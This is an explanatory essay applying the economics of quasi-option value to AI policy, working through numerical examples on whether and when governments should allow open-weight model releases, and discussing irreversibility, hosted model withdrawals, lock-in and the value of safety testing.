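# Quasi-option value and irreversible choices in AI policy

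## The problem of acting now or waiting to learn

Quasi-option value, a concept from the economics of decisions under uncertainty, is what decision-makers gain from being able to use information that arrives later, provided they have not already taken a step that makes it useless. Economists formulated the idea in 1974 to analyze the development of wild land, where a felled forest may never grow back. The same reasoning applies whenever people can act now or later, could not easily undo the action, and would choose better with knowledge they don't yet have. Some choices about artificial intelligence fit this description, and one of the clearest examples is whether to publish a powerful model's weights.

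A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish them in an open-weight release so that anyone can download, run and modify the model.

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow the open-weight release of a capable new model. The example and its numbers are invented, and values are in units of benefit to society. With probability 0.8 the model is benign, and releasing it is worth +10. With probability 0.2 it is harmful, and releasing it is worth −30. The government can also wait a year before deciding. Waiting keeps 90 percent of the value of release, and by the end of the year the government may know whether the model is benign or harmful.

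The two payoffs stand for benefits and risks that people already debate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists among the benefits outside scrutiny of models, safety research that needs direct access to the parameters, and use on local machines when sensitive data cannot leave them. On the risk side, users can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can no longer see how they use it. The framework also notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but nobody can withdraw them after release, an asymmetry that matters more here than any single benefit or risk.

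Governments have begun to face decisions of roughly this kind. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and wanted to approve access customer by customer (Stan 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI could widen that release step by step. Policy on open weights is less settled. American companies' open models were exempt from the voluntary federal review of frontier models (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*), and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, judges that China's government has yet to decide how to balance openness against control. The question is pressing partly because open models are good. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the British government's AI Security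 Institute that leading open models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

### The now-or-never comparison

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. For release it is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 8 − 6 = +2.

Never releasing the model is worth 0. A government that had to choose between these two today, for good, and that cared only about the average result, should therefore release. (A government that disliked gambles as such might refuse this one anyway, but that would be risk aversion, a different reason for caution.)

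The margin is thin, though. Release breaks even when the probability of harm is 0.25, because the expected gain (0.75 × 10) and the expected loss (0.25 × 30) are then both 7.5. The government's estimate is 0.20, so fairly modest bad news would reverse the decision if it came in time.

Most projects spread their costs and benefits over years, and an amount that comes later counts for less. Discounting converts a later amount into its value today. At 10 percent a year, for example, 110 next year is worth 100 now. The net present value (NPV) of a project is its expected benefits minus its expected costs, with later amounts discounted, and the usual rule is to go ahead if the NPV is positive. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, writes the NPV as the value of acting now minus the value of never acting. The rule therefore compares only those two choices and leaves out the option of acting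 later.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a simple example of a net present value (NPV) calculation. For $800, a firm can build a factory that will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there, so the expected price is $100 in every year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the first widget is worth $100 and all the later ones together are worth $1,000, so the factory is worth $1,100 and its NPV is $300. Pindyck accepts this figure if the firm must build today or never, but he objects that most firms could wait a year, see where the price went, and then decide.

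In the release example, +10 and −30 are discounted totals of this sort, and the NPV of release is +2. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes what such a total might include for an open-weight model. It measures welfare as benefits minus harms, discounted over time, with a one-off deduction for losses that persist because nobody can recall copied parameters. Keeping this deduction separate from ordinary misuse helps avoid counting the same harm twice.

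The remaining number in the example is the delay factor, k = 0.9, the share of the value of acting that remains after a year's delay. If the model is benign, a release worth 10 today is worth 9 next year. The lost value has to account for impatience, the research that nobody did in the meantime, the users who went without, and perhaps ground lost to other models. At Pindyck's rate of 10 percent, discounting alone would bring k down to about 0.91, so a k of 0.9 leaves almost nothing for the other losses. It probably understates the loss from waiting in a field where models age fast. If a model is useful for only two or three years before better ones replace it, and a late release does not extend that life, a year's delay could take away far more than a tenth of its value.

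### Holding an option, and learning while one holds it

A call option on a share gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy the share at a fixed price. Pindyck treats an opportunity to invest in the same way. The firm that could build the factory holds an option, and when it builds, it exercises the option, or "kills" it, as Pindyck also puts it. The government in the example holds an option to release the model, which it exercises by publishing the weights. It can still learn afterwards whether the model was harmful, but it can no longer use what it learns to decide whether to release it. Pindyck concludes that the value of this lost chance is a cost of acting, in addition to the money spent.

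Waiting keeps open options that acting now can close. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that its owners can either preserve or clear for farming. Clearing it now settles its use for this period and the next, while preserving it now settles its use only for this period. Conventional analysis compares clearing the forest with committing to preserve it forever, and leaves out the third option of preserving it for now and choosing again later.

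Waiting can never be worse than committing now to preserve the forest, because whoever waits can still preserve it later. Likewise, a government that waits a year can still refuse to release the model at the end of it, so in this example waiting is at least as good as a permanent ban, whatever the numbers. It is harder to tell whether waiting is also better than releasing the model today, because delay has drawbacks and the government may learn nothing during the year.

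To learn, in the sense that matters here, is to revise a probability when evidence comes in, which Bayes's rule in probability theory says how to do. The year may settle the question outright, but evidence is often partial. Suppose that testers spend the year trying to get the model to do serious damage. If it is harmful they will succeed half the time, and if it is benign they will never succeed. A success proves the model harmful. What if they fail? There was a 0.8 chance that the model was benign, and a 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 chance that it was harmful and the testers missed it. The probability of harm is now

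0.1 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.11.

The probability has dropped from 20 percent to 11 percent, although nobody has observed anything happen. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, build their model of AI adoption on this kind of updating, under the motto "no news is good news". Each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate of the chance of one.

On average, the government should expect the tests to leave its estimate of the probability of harm at 0.2. They have a one in ten chance of proving harm, which would raise the estimate to 1, and a nine in ten chance of lowering it to about 0.11. The tests are useful because the government can hold the model back if they prove harm and release it if they don't. If release were the better choice whatever the result, the tests would still be informative, but they would have no value for this decision.

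### Three conditions

Waiting has the special value at issue only if uncertainty, irreversibility and the prospect of learning are all present.

Without uncertainty, the government would have no reason to wait. A government that knew the model was benign would release it today, and one that knew it was harmful would never release it. Without irreversibility, the government could release the model now and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, so it could still act on what it learned. Without learning, the government would end the year with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and face the same choice, having lost a tenth of the value of release.

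People arguing for delay most easily forget the last of these. According to the OECD chapter, waiting achieves nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of work by the economist Joshua Gans, applies this point to the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models. The case for a pause depends on learning about harms during it, so anyone who proposes one needs to explain what people will know at the end that they do not know now.

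The decision-maker must also be able to postpone the decision. According to Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting, and the information has value only because the decision-maker can postpone. Pindyck accepts that a firm may have little or no time to wait if a competitor is about to take the market or a lease is about to run out, and that the less time it has, the closer the plain NPV rule comes to being right.

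When these conditions hold, comparing only acting now with never acting leaves out some of the value of waiting. That omitted value may be large or trivial. Waiting is not necessarily the better choice, because the loss from delaying may be greater.

### Where the idea came from

Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that, in certain important cases, uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs lowers its net benefits and so supports some restriction. In their model, information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value*. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. He proved that planners who substitute expected values for uncertain quantities will take irreversible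 steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Fisher later admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had made this substitution. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994), which drew on the theory of financial options, brought a separate line of work on investment by firms to a wide audience. Economists began applying this reasoning to AI in 2023. Acemoglu and Lensman found little economic analysis of whether slowing a promising technology could ever make sense. They modelled a technology that some industries cannot abandon once it proves harmful, and concluded that society should adopt it gradually.

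Later models have mostly kept the irreversibility but changed other assumptions. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harms are discovered only when people use the technology, and finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially where society can reverse it. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, treats a company's product releases as options, some easy to reverse and some not. *The Suicide Region* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence and derives how much liability for catastrophe the competitors would have to bear before waiting regained its value for them.

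Commey's model is the closest to the release example, and it shows that the example rests on an unstated assumption that everyone goes without the AI model when the government holds it back. In practice, a state agency or a well-funded criminal group may steal the weights, copy the model's abilities through paid access, or switch to a comparable foreign release. Defenders with small budgets often have none of these options. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, a year of withholding delays the defenders more. Even then, Commey does not conclude that release is the right choice, because publication also arms opportunists who would never have found a substitute, and because nobody can take the weights back.

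## Which AI choices are hard to undo

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, but few other choices about AI are as final. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, and a school can drop a tutoring program, though either may lose a lot by doing so. The harder a step is to undo, the more a decision-maker risks by taking it before the evidence is available.

### What it means to undo a choice

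A choice is irreversible, in the sense that matters for quasi-option value, if people cannot later undo it, or can do so only at a cost that is large relative to what is at stake. That makes irreversibility a matter of degree, and the release example shows how the degrees work. Suppose that a harmful model does 3 of its 30 units of damage in the first year and the other 27 later, and that after a year of use everyone knows whether it is harmful. Suppose also that the government could then withdraw it completely at a cost c. As long as c is below 27, the government would pay it, and releasing the model today is worth

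0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (3 + c).

Release is worth 7.4 if withdrawal is free and 5.6 if withdrawal costs 9. At a cost of 27, the value falls back to +2, the same as for a release that nobody can undo. It stays at +2 for higher costs because the government would then rather leave the model in circulation. A reversal can therefore be technically possible but add no value.

Withdrawal might instead be free but succeed only with probability r. Release today is then worth 2 + 5.4r, or 4.7 if r is 0.5. Acemoglu and Lensman include such a probability in their model of AI adoption.

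How bad a harm is and how hard it is to undo are separate questions. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but doesn't justify special precautions. Similarly, nobody can recall the copies of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, but the model is so weak by today's standards that there is little reason to try.

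Leaded petrol, by contrast, was a reversible choice, although it seriously damaged health. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) recounts how governments made the industry switch to unleaded fuel once they judged that the harms outweighed the benefits. The switch couldn't undo past exposure, but it prevented further harm. Severity and irreversibility are therefore separate problems, and *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes a different principle for each. Under the first, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for the option to prevent it later. Under the second, when a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case.

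For quasi-option value, an act's irreversibility depends on which later choices it removes. Sunstein grants the objection that every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back, but still has the same choices tomorrow. A government that withholds a model for a year permanently loses a year of benefits, which the delay factor includes, but it keeps the choice that releasing the model would have removed. People can still disagree about which later choices are worth keeping, but this distinction prevents "irreversible" from applying equally to every act.

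Sunstein also finds that people who call a loss irreversible may mean either of two things. One meaning comes from economics, where an irreversible investment is a sunk cost, money that the investor cannot get back. A firm that buys office computers can resell them only for much less than it paid, so it has reason to wait if it may soon learn that it doesn't need them. The other comes from environmental ethics. When a species of tiger dies out, no sum of money and no other species can replace it. Sunstein calls such losses incommensurable, meaning that people do not value what was lost on the same scale as money. He doesn't mean that it is infinitely valuable, and he notes that people trade such goods off against others all the time.

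The two ideas lead to different advice. The economic one supports giving up some benefit to keep options open, with the amount depending on the details. The ethical one gives no such rule, but implies that people should keep in mind what kind of thing they would lose. Sunstein (2010) discusses this distinction for public health and medicine in *Irreversibility*, and it also applies to AI. If criminals used a released model to kill people, an analyst could include the deaths in the −30, but that would not make them interchangeable with the benefits of better software. Someone who objects on these grounds is disputing the −30, and could still accept that waiting for evidence is worthwhile.

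### What stands in the way, and who could remove it

Some choices are technically impossible to reverse, because they put a file on machines that nobody can find or an idea in people's heads. Others can be reversed, but doing so would cost more than it saved. Politics can also block a reversal that is technically easy. In a 1989 case about environmental review, which Sunstein discusses, the American judge Stephen Breyer worried that officials who approved a project before studying its effects would not cancel it afterwards, because of a psychological "instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". The economist Charles Sims, in a seminar abstract on environmental policy, likewise treats political inflexibility as a separate source of irreversibility. His point about regulation applies to AI policy in both directions, since a ban may be as hard to repeal as a popular product is to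 withdraw.

In other cases, nobody can tell beforehand whether a reversal will work. For example, deleting a dangerous model undoes its creation only if no one has stolen a copy.

How hard a step is to undo also depends on who can undo it. Sometimes the person or firm that took the step can undo it alone, sometimes only a government can, through an order or a law, and sometimes no one can. When only a government can reverse a step, that option is of little use to a developer that has changed its mind.

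### Open weights and hosted access

The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, states without qualification that open-weight releases are irreversible, because there is no way to roll back all the existing copies. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, can take a model down. This deters many casual users, but a determined one can still get the model from anyone who has stored it or posted it elsewhere.

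Even if a government persuaded every known host to delete a model, it could not be sure the recall had succeeded, because someone might have kept a private copy. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, observes more generally that outsiders may never know whether an attempt to restore the earlier state has been enough.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it also can no longer correct the model for all users at once, as a company that hosts its model can. The developer can publish a better version, but it cannot make anyone adopt it, and firms that have built products on the old version inherit its flaws.

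Governments keep some influence after a model is published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work then if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Running such models requires computing power, as Webster mentions, and this is one obstacle to their use. Such controls might slow the use of a published model or keep some people from using it at scale, but they would not restore the choice of whether to publish it.

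Since little can be done after release, most of the protection has to come before it. For example, developers can remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective as defences added after training against people who try to retrain a model for harm, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight models and their regulation, finds that developers' safety practices differ widely and that there are no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to release a model.

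A developer can choose among several levels of access between full secrecy and full openness. It may let people use a model only through an app, let their software send requests to the model, or let them adapt the model on the developer's own servers. At all these levels, the developer keeps the weights and can close access again.

A hosted model can be withdrawn within hours, as happened in June 2026. The American developer Anthropic had just made Fable 5 widely available. Fable 5 was a limited version of Mythos 5, a more capable model that Anthropic offered to only a few customers because of cybersecurity fears. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a government order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic concluded that it could comply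 only by disabling the models for every customer. Both were offline by 10:29 that evening, when the Associated Press reported the news in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

The withdrawal was reversible. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 was available again worldwide a day later (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*). The interruption had lasted 19 days.

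Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, so a government can evidently undo a hosted deployment that the developer would rather keep. However, the order concerned foreign nationals, and Americans lost access too. Fable 5 had been on general release for only a few days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers had an alternative. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for three years could be much harder, even though the technical step would be the same.

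Withdrawing a model also does not erase what it has already produced. Users keep the programs it wrote, and an attacker who used it to find a software weakness still knows about it. Competitors may also have kept its answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, so some of a hosted model's abilities can survive in other companies' models after its own developer has switched it off.

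### Training methods and stronger models

Ideas are even harder to take back than files. Researchers who know how to train a certain kind of model can't unlearn it, and they take the knowledge with them when they change jobs. A developer can keep a method secret, but competitors who see the finished model learn that such a method exists.

Releasing an AI model can be hard to undo even when its weights are kept private. OpenAI did not publish the weights of o1, a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed comparably to o1 on several benchmarks, according to Bengio and colleagues. The similar scores do not show how much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI and how much it worked out for itself, but either way OpenAI could not have stopped the spread of such models by withdrawing o1.

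In principle, training a stronger model is easier to undo than spreading a method. The developer can decline to deploy the model or can delete it, though deletion is itself hard to undo. But it cannot recover the cost of training, which Bengio and colleagues put at hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, and this changes its later decisions. Suppose a company spends $300 million on training and then learns that the model will earn only $200 million more than it costs to run. The company would not have trained the model had it known, but with the money already spent, it does better to deploy the model than to shelve it. Any safety concern discovered after training therefore has to outweigh $200 million of earnings. Before training, the same concern would have been one more reason against a project that was already going to lose money.

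A trained model can also be stolen, and the thief could discard its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and they expect some of the necessary improvements, such as securing the hardware supply, to take years. Training a model and locking it away is therefore reversible with a probability below one. That probability depends on the developer's security, and nobody has a good estimate of it. A theft might also stay secret, and the developer would then wrongly believe that it still had a choice.

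### AI in schools, firms and armed forces

An institution that has built AI into its work could technically go back, but the money and effort it has put into the new arrangement and the state of the alternative it left behind make that hard. Gans uses two historical cases to show how the alternative can fall behind. Electric and petrol cars competed at the start of the twentieth century, and petrol won. Although people have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more, drivers have only recently begun to switch in large numbers. In nuclear power, heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But developers chose light-water reactors for submarines, private companies followed them, and the other designs lagged behind.

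Gans also offers a model that helps distinguish being locked in to a technology from having good reason to keep it. Each research step raises the technology's benefit by Δ, while its possible harm δ is fixed between Δ and 2Δ. After one step, the harm would exceed the benefit, so society should drop the technology if the harm proves real. After two steps, the benefit exceeds the harm, and society may do better to keep the technology even though dropping it is no harder than before. People's continued use of a harmful AI system is therefore weak evidence that they are locked in. One would need to know whether they would still choose it if switching were free.

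Dependence on AI can affect people's judgement as well as their budgets. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article about the international report, cites early findings suggesting that reliance on AI tools weakens critical thinking and encourages automation bias, the habit of trusting an automated system without enough scrutiny. If this holds up, an institution that has used AI for a long time may be less able to notice that it should stop. Bengio and colleagues call the extreme case "passive loss of control", in which society relies so heavily on AI for its decisions that humans lose control without any system seizing it.

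The obstacles to reversing a decision to use AI probably differ a good deal between institutions. A school can return to its old lessons within a year or so if its teachers still know how to give them, though pupils who have already left will not repeat their schooling. A firm that has reorganised its departments around AI and let staff go would have to hire again, while its competitors may still be using AI to keep their costs down. For an army, the main obstacle may be the enemy's AI. Its commanders could go back to slower human decisions at any time, but would hesitate to do so if the enemy did not. In each case somebody has the power to reverse the decision, but they may not be willing to accept the consequences.

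### Many small steps, and a step others have already taken

Someone who checks whether each step can be undone can still miss that the steps together are hard to undo. Suppose a ministry's twenty departments adopt an AI system one after another, and the ministry later has second thoughts. By then, returning a department to the old procedures would save 10, but it would cost 1 for every department still using the system, including the one returning, because all their records would have to be made compatible again. If only one department has switched, going back costs 1 and is clearly worth it. If all twenty have switched, the first return costs 20, the next 19, and so on down to 1. Returning them all would cost 210 and save 200, so the ministry would rather keep the system, even though no single adoption was hard to undo at the time.

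A series of open-weight releases raises a related difficulty, although each release is itself permanent. Regulators can judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large risk even if each one looked acceptable. Both cases are a reason to judge the whole course of action at the start, when stopping is still easy, as well as each step when it comes.

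The marginal test is more helpful when an equivalent model is already free to download. Suppose the government's decision would then change only a tenth of the outcome, so that release brings +1 if the model is benign and −3 if it is harmful. The expected value of release is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. The odds are the same as before, and the government might still learn something by waiting, but it has little left to protect or gain because the existing model has already removed most of the option. This may be fairly common behind the frontier, where, as Webster notes, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot offer capable models that customers can run themselves.

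It is harder to show that two models are equivalent. Models with similar scores on general benchmarks may differ in the one ability that worries a regulator, and a developer that wants to publish has an incentive to find a match. Anthropic made this kind of argument about Fable 5. The government apparently feared that users could get around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that other publicly available models could find the same software vulnerabilities without a bypass. This argument covered only a few minor vulnerabilities in one demonstration, so it was much narrower than a claim that the models were equally dangerous overall.

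"Publicly available" can also mean two things. If people can download the equivalent model, nobody can withdraw it, so one more release changes little. If they can only use it on its developer's servers, the developer or a government can still switch it off, but publishing the weights of an equally capable model would make switching it off pointless.

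## Quasi-option value: what learning adds to the value of waiting

In the release example, waiting a year has two advantages over never releasing the model: the government can still choose to release later, and it may know more by then. Traeger separates them in a two-period framework.

### Three values of holding back

In the first period the government chooses x₁, which is 1 if it releases the model and 0 if it holds the model back. In the second period it chooses x₂ in the same way, except that x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1, because nobody can undo a release. θ (theta) is what the government doesn't know in the first period, here whether the model is benign or harmful. Welfare is u₁(x₁) in the first period and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second, with u₂ already discounted. E means the expected value over θ.

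What it is worth to hold back now depends on what the government will be able to do later. If it will learn θ before it chooses again, holding back is worth

Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)].

The 0 in V(0) means that x₁ is 0, the l stands for learning, and "max" means that the government picks whichever x₂ is better. It picks separately for each θ, and the averaging comes afterwards. If the government can postpone the decision (p) but will learn nothing, it has to pick a single x₂ for all cases, so the averaging comes first:

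Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)].

If the choice is now or never (n), holding back means holding back for good:

Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)].

Releasing the model today is worth V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)] in all three cases, since nothing remains to be chosen afterwards. The quantities that matter are differences between these values:

QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)

SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)

NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0)

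Quasi-option value (QOV) is the gain from learning if the government holds back today. Simple option value (SOV) is the gain from still being able to act next year, assuming the government learns nothing new by then.

With a delay factor of 0.9, releasing the model next year is worth 9 if it is benign and −27 if it is harmful. A government that never releases it gets 0. One that can postpone but not learn would release it next year, because the expected value, 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 27 = 1.8, is more than 0. One that first learns which kind it is would release only a benign model, for an expected value of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. So SOV is 1.8 and QOV is 7.2 − 1.8 = 5.4, which equals the expected harm the government avoids by learning, 0.2 × 27.

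QOV can never be negative. A government that knows θ could ignore it and act as it would have without that knowledge, which would give it Vᵖ(0), so using the knowledge can't leave it with less. Fisher and Krutilla (1983) prove this in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* with Jensen's inequality, which here implies that choosing the best action for each value of θ gives an average result at least as high as choosing one action for all of them. QOV is zero when the government would make the same choice whatever it learned. SOV can't be negative either, because a government that may act later is free not to.

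### The decision rule

The government should hold back if Vˡ(0) is greater than V(1). The difference between them is

Vˡ(0) − V(1) = [Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)] + [Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)] − [V(1) − Vⁿ(0)] = QOV + SOV − NPV.

Acting now is therefore better only if NPV exceeds QOV + SOV. In the example, QOV + SOV is 7.2 and NPV is 2, so waiting is better by 5.2.

The value of waiting includes SOV as well as QOV, so comparing QOV alone with NPV can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose that the year's research would reveal a harmful model only one time in five. QOV would then be about 1.1, which is less than the NPV of 2, and a government that compared only these two numbers might release the model now. But if it waits, it can still release the model next year, and loses only the part of the NPV that depends on releasing now. With SOV included, waiting is worth about 2.9, so it is the better choice.

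When the NPV is positive and delay shrinks all payoffs by the factor k, as here, SOV is k × NPV. The condition for waiting then becomes

QOV > (1 − k) × NPV.

The left side is the value that learning adds, and the right side is the value lost by delaying. In the release example, that loss is only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

### How good the evidence has to be

Suppose the year's tests catch a harmful model with probability q and never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the government releases the model. The tests prevent the harm of 27 only if the model is harmful and they catch it, so QOV is 0.2 × 27 × q = 5.4q. Waiting is better when 5.4q exceeds 0.2, or when q is greater than about 0.04.

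This test is very weak. It would miss 24 of every 25 harmful models, and because only one model in five is harmful, it would detect a harmful model only 0.8 percent of the time. The government would almost always release the model a year late and gain nothing from the delay. Waiting is still slightly better, because a 0.8 percent chance of avoiding a loss of 27 is worth about 0.216, and the loss from waiting is only 0.2.

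Waiting a year loses little in this example because the odds are nearly balanced, which makes release today barely worthwhile. If the model is less likely to be harmful, waiting loses more and the tests are less likely to find harm. The table shows how large q must be for waiting to be the better choice. "None" means that even a perfect test would not justify waiting.

| Probability of harm | NPV of release today | q needed if k = 0.9 | q needed if k = 0.7 | q needed if k = 0.5 |
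|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 6 | 0.22 | 0.86 | none |
| 0.05 | 8 | 0.59 | none | none |
| 0.02 | 9.2 | none | none | none |

On these numbers, a government that puts the chance of harm at 2 percent should release the model at once, even though the harm would be irreversible and three times as large as the benefit.

Crossing the threshold also doesn't mean that the government gains much by waiting. When q is 0.04, waiting is better by less than 0.02, so a testing programme that cost 0.1 would outweigh the advantage. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that information usually takes resources to gather and isn't worth gathering if it costs more than its expected value.

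False alarms are a further problem for weak tests. Suppose a test flags one harmful model in ten and one benign model in twenty, and the government withholds every flagged model. Withholding benign models reduces QOV by 0.8 × 0.05 × 9 = 0.36, from 0.54 to 0.18. That is just below the 0.2 lost by delaying a year, so the government should release the model today.

A weak test is even less useful when the model looks too dangerous to release. If the probability of harm is 0.3, the NPV of release is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, and the government would hold the model back today with or without a test. A test that catches one harmful model in ten would not change that decision. Even after a clean result, the probability of harm would be about 0.28, still above the break-even point of 0.25, so QOV is zero. It becomes positive only if the test catches more than about 22 percent of harmful models. With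 a perfect test, QOV would be 6.3, which here comes entirely from benign models that the government would otherwise never have released. The prospect of good evidence is therefore a reason not to impose a permanent ban.

### What the original papers established

Economists have defined quasi-option value in several ways, which Graham-Tomasi (1985) compares in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*. Arrow and Fisher described it as a reduction in the net benefits of development. Henry's "irreversibility effect" is also a reduction, but he measured it against a case in which the planner is certain of the future. Others have treated it as a shadow tax, a notional charge on the irreversible step that would lead a planner who ignores learning to make the right choice. In the release example, the charge would be 5.4. A government that expected to learn nothing would then compare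 1.8 for waiting with 2 − 5.4 = −3.4 for releasing the model, and would wait.

In Arrow and Fisher's model, benefits rise or fall in proportion to the amount of land developed, so it is always best to develop either all of the land or none of it. Publishing an AI model's weights is a similar all-or-nothing choice. Arrow and Fisher proved that a planner who expects to learn is never more inclined to develop now than one who doesn't.

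Hanemann clarified how QOV relates to the value of information, a standard concept in decision theory. The value of information is the amount by which learning improves the best result the decision-maker can expect. The government's best choice is to release the model today, for 2, if it can't learn, and to wait, for 7.2, if it can. The value of information is therefore 5.2, a little less than the QOV of 5.4, because the government has to wait a year to benefit from the information. QOV leaves out the loss from this delay, since it assumes that the government is holding back anyway. Fisher and Krutilla report from Hanemann's work that QOV is a conditional value of information and is always at least as large as the unconditional one.

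Other sources may use the name "quasi-option value" for the smaller figure. The OECD chapter defines QOV as the value of waiting minus the value of acting now or never acting, whichever is higher. In this example that gives 5.2, which is also the Dixit–Pindyck option value.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warned that some of the conclusions need to be modified when the decision-maker chooses how much to develop rather than whether to develop. In particular, the prospect of learning doesn't always favour developing less now.

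An invented case shows how this can happen. A ministry can introduce an AI system in none, half or all of its offices, and can expand it later but never remove it. From next year on, having no system is worth 7. The value of having the system depends on which of two equally likely possibilities is true. If the system works best alongside offices that don't use it, having it in half the offices is worth 10 and having it in all of them is worth 0. If it works only when every office uses it, half is worth 0 and all is worth 10. Introducing the system in any offices this year adds an extra 1.

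If the ministry will learn nothing, starting in half the offices is worth 1 + 5 = 6, and so is starting in all of them. Staying out is worth 7, so it should stay out. If it will learn which case holds, staying out this year is worth 10, because it can introduce the system next year at the right scale. But starting in half the offices is worth 1 + 10 = 11, because it can still reach the right scale from there. The prospect of learning therefore makes the ministry do more now. Starting gives up the option of having no system, but that option was attractive only as a safe choice for a ministry that didn't know which case held.

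The case depends on the unusual feature that half a system can be worse than either no system or a full one. Graham-Tomasi shows that if each additional unit of development brings less benefit than the one before, a planner who expects to learn will never develop more now than one who does not, and will usually develop less. Fisher and Krutilla get a similar result by dividing the land into plots and deciding on each separately, provided that the benefits of developing one plot do not depend on the others. A regulator who approves an AI system one use at a time might meet this condition if the uses are unrelated, but probably not if they share data and staff. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the tendency to do less now holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period for more in another.

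### Two misreadings

A positive QOV does not by itself justify waiting. In 1984 the economist A. Myrick Freeman disputed Arrow and Fisher's claim that QOV is always positive. Fisher and Hanemann replied that Freeman had confused QOV with the net benefit of preservation, which is QOV + SOV − NPV and can be negative. Arrow and Fisher wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual, so an irreversible step can still be justified.

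One of Traeger's examples illustrates the difference. A project costs 1 and will return either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so its NPV is 1. If a year's delay multiplies everything by k, SOV is k and QOV is k/2, because learning saves the investor a wasted outlay half the time. Waiting is therefore worth 1.5k, and is better than investing now only if k is greater than two thirds. At k = 0.6, QOV is 0.3, but waiting is worth only 0.9, so the investor should still go ahead at once.

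Traeger also considers a version in which the successful project returns only 2. The NPV and SOV are then both zero, so any k above zero justifies waiting. QOV is k/2 in both versions, so an analyst who knew only the QOV could not tell whether the investor should wait.

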